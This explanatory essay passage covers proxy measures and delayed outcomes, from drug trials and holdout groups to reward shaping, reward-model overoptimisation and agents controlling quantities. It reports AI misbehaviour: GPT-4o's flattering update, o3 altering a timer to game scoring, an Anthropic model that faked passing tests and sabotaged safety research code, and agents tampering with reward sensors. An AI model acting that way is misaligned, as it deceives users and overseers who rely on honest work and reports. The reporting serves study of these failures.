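This correction works like the Kalman filter's correction of the estimated water level in the tank, except that the quantity being estimated lies in the future. To decide which show to recommend, the system can use Thompson sampling, a common method that draws a random value from each show's predicted range and picks the show with the highest draw. A new show with a wide range sometimes wins, so the system keeps collecting data on it. As the range narrows, the system settles on shows that people are likely to keep listening to. In tests on podcast data, the approach of McDonald and colleagues did substantially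 better than either waiting for full results or relying on short-term proxies.

The predictions depend on correlations from earlier shows. If the service starts recommending shows to people who would never have looked for them, those people may try an episode and leave, so first-week listening would overstate how long they stay. This error will not appear in the data until the first of these listeners have had enough time to leave.

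### Checking the decision afterwards

Regulators and companies can act on an early measure and still collect the late result. Regulators use confirmatory trials, and online companies use holdout groups, which are small random shares of users who keep the old version after everyone else has the new one. Companies can also periodically re-estimate the relation between early and late measures as more late results become complete. All three methods allow an immediate first decision, but they differ in how long they take to correct it if it was wrong.

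| Remedy | Time until it can correct a mistake | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial | usually several years | patients may take a useless or harmful drug in the meantime |
| Long-run holdout | a few months to two years | some users go without an improvement, and engineers must maintain two versions |
| Periodic re-estimation | at least one full outcome period, such as 60 days | needs many similar past cases and cannot settle a single one |

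Confirmatory trials are the slowest, and many run late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still being verified were past their deadline. For 23 uses that the FDA approved based on trials without a comparison group and that were later withdrawn, withdrawal took 5.0 years on average and up to 10.1 years. In July 2026, the oldest approval still awaiting confirmation was from 2009, for the lymphoma drug Folotyn. Its confirmatory results were originally due in 2017.

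Accelerated approvals convert to full approval nearly two years sooner when the confirmatory trial is already running at the time they are granted, according to FDA data reported in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to require an early start. The comparison isn't randomised, and companies may start early with the drugs they trust most, so the requirement itself may save less than two years.

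A holdout is easier to run than a confirmatory trial because the company chooses the control group at launch and controls what it sees. Patients can often get an approved drug outside the trial, so they have less reason to accept a chance of receiving something else. A holdout also reduces total use very little. If a change raises use by 0.5 per cent and 1 per cent of users go without it, the service loses 0.005 per cent of its use. However, companies often keep updating the new version while the holdout runs. The final difference then reflects all the changes and may be weak evidence of the effect of the one approved using the early measure.

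Re-estimation spreads the burden over many decisions, but it can use only experiments that somebody continued. Teams usually stop experiments that look clearly bad, so they have less evidence on whether a poor early result predicts a poor late one. A formula that works for one kind of change can also fail for another. One expert at the workshop described a form of Goodhart's law in which a company finds that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 use rises immediately, but the company has to wait until day 60 to learn whether it still predicts day-60 use.

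## Proxy rewards in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that led to a reward more likely in future. Training may need millions of rewards, and developers can seldom measure the intended outcome that many times. The effect of a tutoring program's lessons may not show until an exam a year later. A doctor who takes ten minutes to check each medical answer would need about 80 working years to check a million. Nobody has a precise definition of a "helpful" reply. Developers therefore base the reward on a proxy signal, such as whether code passes a set of software tests or how highly another model rates a reply.

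A training reward differs from a stop signal. The reward changes the program's parameters during training, and developers usually fix those parameters before release. The finished agent then stops in response to what it has read and done so far. Usually, the agent acts, reads the result, and repeats until it calls a "terminal action" that ends the run, as *Mimosa Framework* (2026) describes for research agents built on language models. It may receive no reward when it stops. A coding agent might stop when its tests pass because passing tests earned rewards in training, but an agent trained on a good reward could also stop too early.

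### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose a robot has to move through squares A, B and C to reach a goal square, where it receives a reward of 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ* = 0.9. In a large maze, a robot that moves at random might never reach the goal, so designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus is safe. The designer gives each state a number *F*, called its potential, which is a guess at how promising that state is. Each move then earns an extra

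*γF*(next state) − *F*(state)

Let *F* be 1 at A, 2 at B and 3 at C. At the goal, where the run ends, *F* has to be 0. The direct route earns these extra amounts:

| Move | Extra reward | Weight for delay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 0.81 | −2.43 |
| Total | | | −1.00 |

The total is −*F*(A), whatever the potentials of the squares in between. Each of those potentials enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the robot arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the weights for delay make the two amounts equal. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, only the two ends of a route of *T* moves remain:

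total = *γ*^*T* *F*(last state) − *F*(first state)

A robot that goes from A to B, back to A, and then to the goal collects five extra amounts, which also add up to −1. Without shaping, the direct route is worth 8.1 and the detour 6.56. Shaping subtracts 1 from both, so the direct route stays ahead by the same margin.

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 4 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. The direct route is worth 18.9, but going back and forth between A and B forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.81), or 21.1, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Ng and colleagues traced real failures to bonuses like this. In one, a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for progress towards its destination but not penalised for moving away learned to ride in circles.

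*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, as the move from A to B does. The theorem is therefore not quite explained by saying, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Looping gives no advantage only because the whole discounted sum of shaping rewards is the same for every policy. This is also why the potential must be 0 wherever a run can end, a condition stated in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If two exits had different potentials, the robot would have a reason unrelated to the task to prefer one of them.

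The theorem's converse is that any other bonus that depends only on the move can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer needs to know something about the environment to use one. A badly guessed potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The added term resembles the change in prediction that drives temporal-difference learning, and a good potential likewise gives the learner earlier information about a late result.

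Potential-based shaping preserves which policies are optimal under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the reward of 10 at the goal is itself a poor proxy, the robot will learn to collect it sooner, and no choice of potential will correct that reward.

### Reward models and overoptimisation

For a chatbot, the starting reward usually comes from people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. In the standard version, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is fast and inexpensive to run, but it is trained on only a limited number of comparisons.

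Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as this pressure increases, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-*n* selection, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gain in the true score, meaning the gold model's score, followed

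gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the answers that selection produces, where *p* is an answer's probability after selection and *q* is its original probability. For best-of-*n*, the usual formula for the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

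The gain peaks where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero, which is at *d* = *a*/2*b*. It is back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the numbers are:

| Answers to choose from, *n* | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

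Best-of-*n* is less likely to over-optimize the proxy because *d* grows slowly with *n*. Reinforcement learning can increase *d* much more. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve the true score and to degrade it, but that the relation between proxy score and true score is similar for the two methods.

Ordinary, independent noise does not make the true score peak and then fall. A fall means that the errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers, as they did with the faulty sensor.

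The proxy score can't be used to find the peak, because it keeps rising after the true score starts to fall. Estimating *a* and *b* requires true scores, and outside an experiment with a gold model, those are the slow human judgements that the reward model was meant to replace. Someone who estimates *b* at half its real value will aim for *d* = *a*/*b*, where the gain is zero.

Developers can sometimes manage with fewer slow measurements, though. Gao and colleagues found that *a* and *b* change smoothly with the size of the reward model, and that larger chatbots peak at about the same divergence as smaller ones. A developer could therefore measure the peak on a small system and use it to estimate where a larger one will peak, as long as the pattern holds.

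The problem persists in some newer methods that train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their performance rises and falls in much the same way. The curve *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) fitted best, though a quadratic in *d* did about as well. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the "true" score was also a proxy.

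### When to stop optimising

More comparisons make a better reward model, and one would expect it to tolerate more pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. In their model, the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and a fraction *p* of all answers suits any given question. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the average gain cannot exceed

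*σ*√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The part with *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any of the others. On average, about 2*pM* of the compared answers suit the question, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly *σ*√(2 log 2*pM*) above the mean.

If *p* is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6*σ*, and increasing the divergence beyond 6.4 doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.2*σ*.

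Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, while a straight line in *M* explained only 57.1 per cent. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form can't be determined from those runs. The evidence for √(log *M*) was clearer with the larger reward models.

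The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they fall. Its proof uses an ideal proxy, the expected true score given the data, and more pressure on such a proxy never lowers the true score on average. Real reward models fall short of this ideal. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues still used the gold model to find each peak, so their formula can suggest a sensible amount of pressure but doesn't replace the slow measure.

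In 2024, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived an early-stopping rule that needs no true scores during training. The rule represents the proxy and the true reward as two directions and requires an upper limit, *θ*, on the angle between them. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight along the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to move along it, at a growing angle to the proxy. The true reward is certain to rise only while that angle is less than 90° − *θ* (60° if *θ* is 30°), so the rule stops training when the angle reaches that value.

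The rule is designed for the worst true reward that *θ* allows, so it will often stop too soon for the actual one. The developer also has to supply *θ*, which takes at least some knowledge of the true reward. The slow measure therefore enters the method through *θ*, a single number that the developer can estimate beforehand.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on several reward signals. In April 2025, its update to the GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had seen that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began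 restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is informative. But users sometimes reward agreement. Although each change had looked beneficial by itself, OpenAI believes that the new signals together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main reward gives an accurate answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. The flattering answer wins once user ratings make up more than 40 per cent of the total. If user ratings start with no weight, three changes that each give them another 15 per cent of the total would together make the flattering answer win, though any one of them alone would not.

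OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding and general behaviour, but no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial with a small group of users, which went well. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which were close to what the new reward had trained the model to produce. Errors introduced by a training reward tend to score well on a test that uses the same proxy.

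In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Its later account added tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for volunteers, and a commitment to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. These changes are sensible, but long-term satisfaction takes a long time to observe, and a company that updates its model every few months has the same difficulty measuring it as any other online service.

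Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes its explanation in the longer one as an early assessment. The company didn't publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the signal caused.

### Reward hacking

Training GPT-4o satisfied some of its users' real preferences at the expense of others. In reward hacking, by contrast, a program earns its reward without doing the task, like a pump that circulates water through its own flow meter. Coding tasks offer many ways to do this because the scoring is often automated.

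METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and altered the timer instead. METR suggested that o3 hacked the research tasks more often because it could read their full scoring code. The rates depended heavily on the tasks, and newer models have since replaced o3, so these figures are a poor estimate for current models.

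In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to make failing tests look as if they had passed. At about the same point in training, its behaviour worsened elsewhere. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic arranged for the cheating to happen, the experiment is evidence of what reward hacking can lead to but does not show how often it occurs.

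Reward hacking can also develop after release if an agent keeps learning from a record of its own results. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes an agent that starts out following the rules, then breaks one and receives a higher reward. The agent stores the episode in its memory, which makes the next violation more likely. In a group, other agents can copy the violation. A mouse recalibrates in a similar way when it learns from a meal, but the delayed result in the agent's memory is the reward, which is the faulty signal.

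### Keeping a quantity within bounds

Many real tasks require the right amount of something rather than as much as possible. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold such an amount steady. It ran each task ten times on each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model read the full history, the current state and its latest rewards, then replied with a number or a pair of numbers.

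In the simplest task, the model chose how much to eat while a random disturbance moved an internal level up or down. The model earned one point per unit eaten, but when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of error. Another version had two independent levels. The remaining tasks were harvesting a resource that regrows and dividing effort between two goals that each bring diminishing returns.

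| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| One level to hold steady | both models mostly succeeded |
| Two levels to hold steady | both models sometimes drove one level far past its target, or neglected one |
| A resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Two goals with diminishing returns | both models tended to pursue one goal and drop the other |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose not to report failure rates. They describe kinds of failure and publish the logs, so their results show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

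In the worst run shown in the paper, GPT-4o mini handled two levels sensibly for a few steps, then began adding more and more to one of them. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time to a level that was 10,984 above its target of 100. That step earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for the excess. The model could only add, so it would have had to wait for the level to drift back down. At one unit a step, the average drift in the single-level task, returning to the target would take about 11,000 steps.

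The rewards were visible in the prompt and severely penalised the behaviour, so this was not reward hacking. Delay was not the problem either, since each action took effect before the next reading. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have continued the pattern of their own recent replies, or followed a general tendency to maximise. Repeating the task without the history of past replies would help to separate these explanations, because the models would have no pattern to continue.

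Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say in an earlier summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models that go wrong in this way usually don't recover. One printed run shows a partial recovery, in which GPT-4o mini added almost nothing between steps 62 and 66 while the excess in one level fell from 48 to 31. It then resumed adding 5 units a step. An explicit hint to balance the two goals improved results in the last task, although some runs still failed.

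Newer thermostat experiments fit the finding that a single level is manageable. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models that controlled a heater and a fan in a small box for about six hours, making a decision every minute. The smaller models often misunderstood what the heater or fan would do. The two most capable, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, followed the target temperature accurately. They worked more smoothly and used less energy when they could try out a plan on a forward model, a physical simulation of the next ten minutes.

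Training also helps. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained for the task, kept a temperature within 2 °C of its target over runs of 500 steps. Without that training, the same model was 39.5 per cent accurate. Neither study required a model to balance two levels, so neither repeats the task on which the BioBlue models failed most severely.

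### Orders already on the way

Ordering stock involves a delay, which BioBlue lacks. In the Beer Game, a management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain, and deliveries take time. A player who is 12 cases short orders 12, sees the same shortage a week later because nothing has arrived, and orders 12 more. A controller makes the same mistake when it corrects an error twice because it doesn't track its last correction. This over-ordering turns small changes in customer demand into large swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect.

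People fail to count all the stock on its way to them, even when they know how customer demand varies and face no price changes or shortages. According to research summarised in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), language models make the same mistake. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that the same model can also place different orders in the same situation, which adds to the swings in orders.

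The most recent test, *MANGO Arena* (2026), had three language models play a similar game. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard stock-keeping rule. One retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0, although nothing in the game made large orders cheaper. The models mentioned incoming shipments in their explanations, so the swings can't be due only to forgetting them. The models seem to have let stock run down and then ordered in bursts.

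Customers were hardly affected, because every model met at least 94 per cent of demand in every game. The chain's total score was below that of the scripted rules in five of six comparisons, but a retailer that monitors only its own shelves would have no reason to change.

### How far the comparison with biology goes

A language model acting on delayed feedback can overshoot, just as an animal that eats quickly can eat too much before its gut responds. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a climate chamber whose temperature responds with a time constant of about three hours. One hour after a change, only 28 per cent of the effect is visible. An agent that took this for the full effect would make the change more than three times too large.

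Machine learning also relies on partial signals. A thumbs-up measures whether an answer pleased someone, as sweetness measures whether a molecule fits a receptor, and either can match the intended outcome most of the time. These signals need recalibration too. A mouse's own gut corrects its response to a flavour, but a released model with fixed parameters is more like a platelet, which can't adjust its response after a bad clot, so its developers have to gather the late results and retrain it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes building agents with a fast loop that keeps to the current goal and a slow loop that revises the goal when the fast one keeps failing. This is the cascade arrangement of the distillation column, and here too the slow loop needs some evidence of its own about the outcome.

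The throat signal in mice and the reward signal in machine learning developed differently. Natural selection favoured mice that survived and bred, not those with the strongest throat signal. A signal that ended drinking at the wrong time reduced a mouse's chances of doing either, so the signal was tested against the outcome over many generations. Training instead rewards a high score directly, and the outcome has no effect unless a developer measures it.

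An animal has several signals to stop eating, which reach the brain by different routes, so a sweetener that affects taste neurons does not change the signals from the stomach and blood. The checks on a language model, by contrast, are often correlated. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons share many errors, which may be why combining them reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. If two checks each miss 5 per cent of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same failure in 2.6 per cent of cases, about ten times as often as independent checks would.

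A mouse that ignored every satiation signal would still be limited by the size of its stomach, but GPT-4o mini had no such physical limit and could type 325 as easily as 3. Engineers can add limits from outside. The climate agent in *Narrow and Deep* could change only one setting, within a fixed range, and by no more than 3 °C in total. That cap allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C when the task called for 0.6, so a limit tight enough to prevent a runaway may also interfere with ordinary work.

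*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes putting the limits inside the agent, as internal variables that each have a safe range. Success at the task can't offset the penalty for leaving that range. But an agent can cheat to meet a bounded goal, as people could with a quota of rat tails. If tampering with the sensor is easier than doing the work, the agent will gain by tampering again each time the need returns. The experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) address this case. They use rewards that satiate, and in some runs the agent can tamper with those rewards for a penalty of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Addictive drugs show that mice can take the same shortcut, but mice rarely come across one, while a program that can edit its own files may always have one available.
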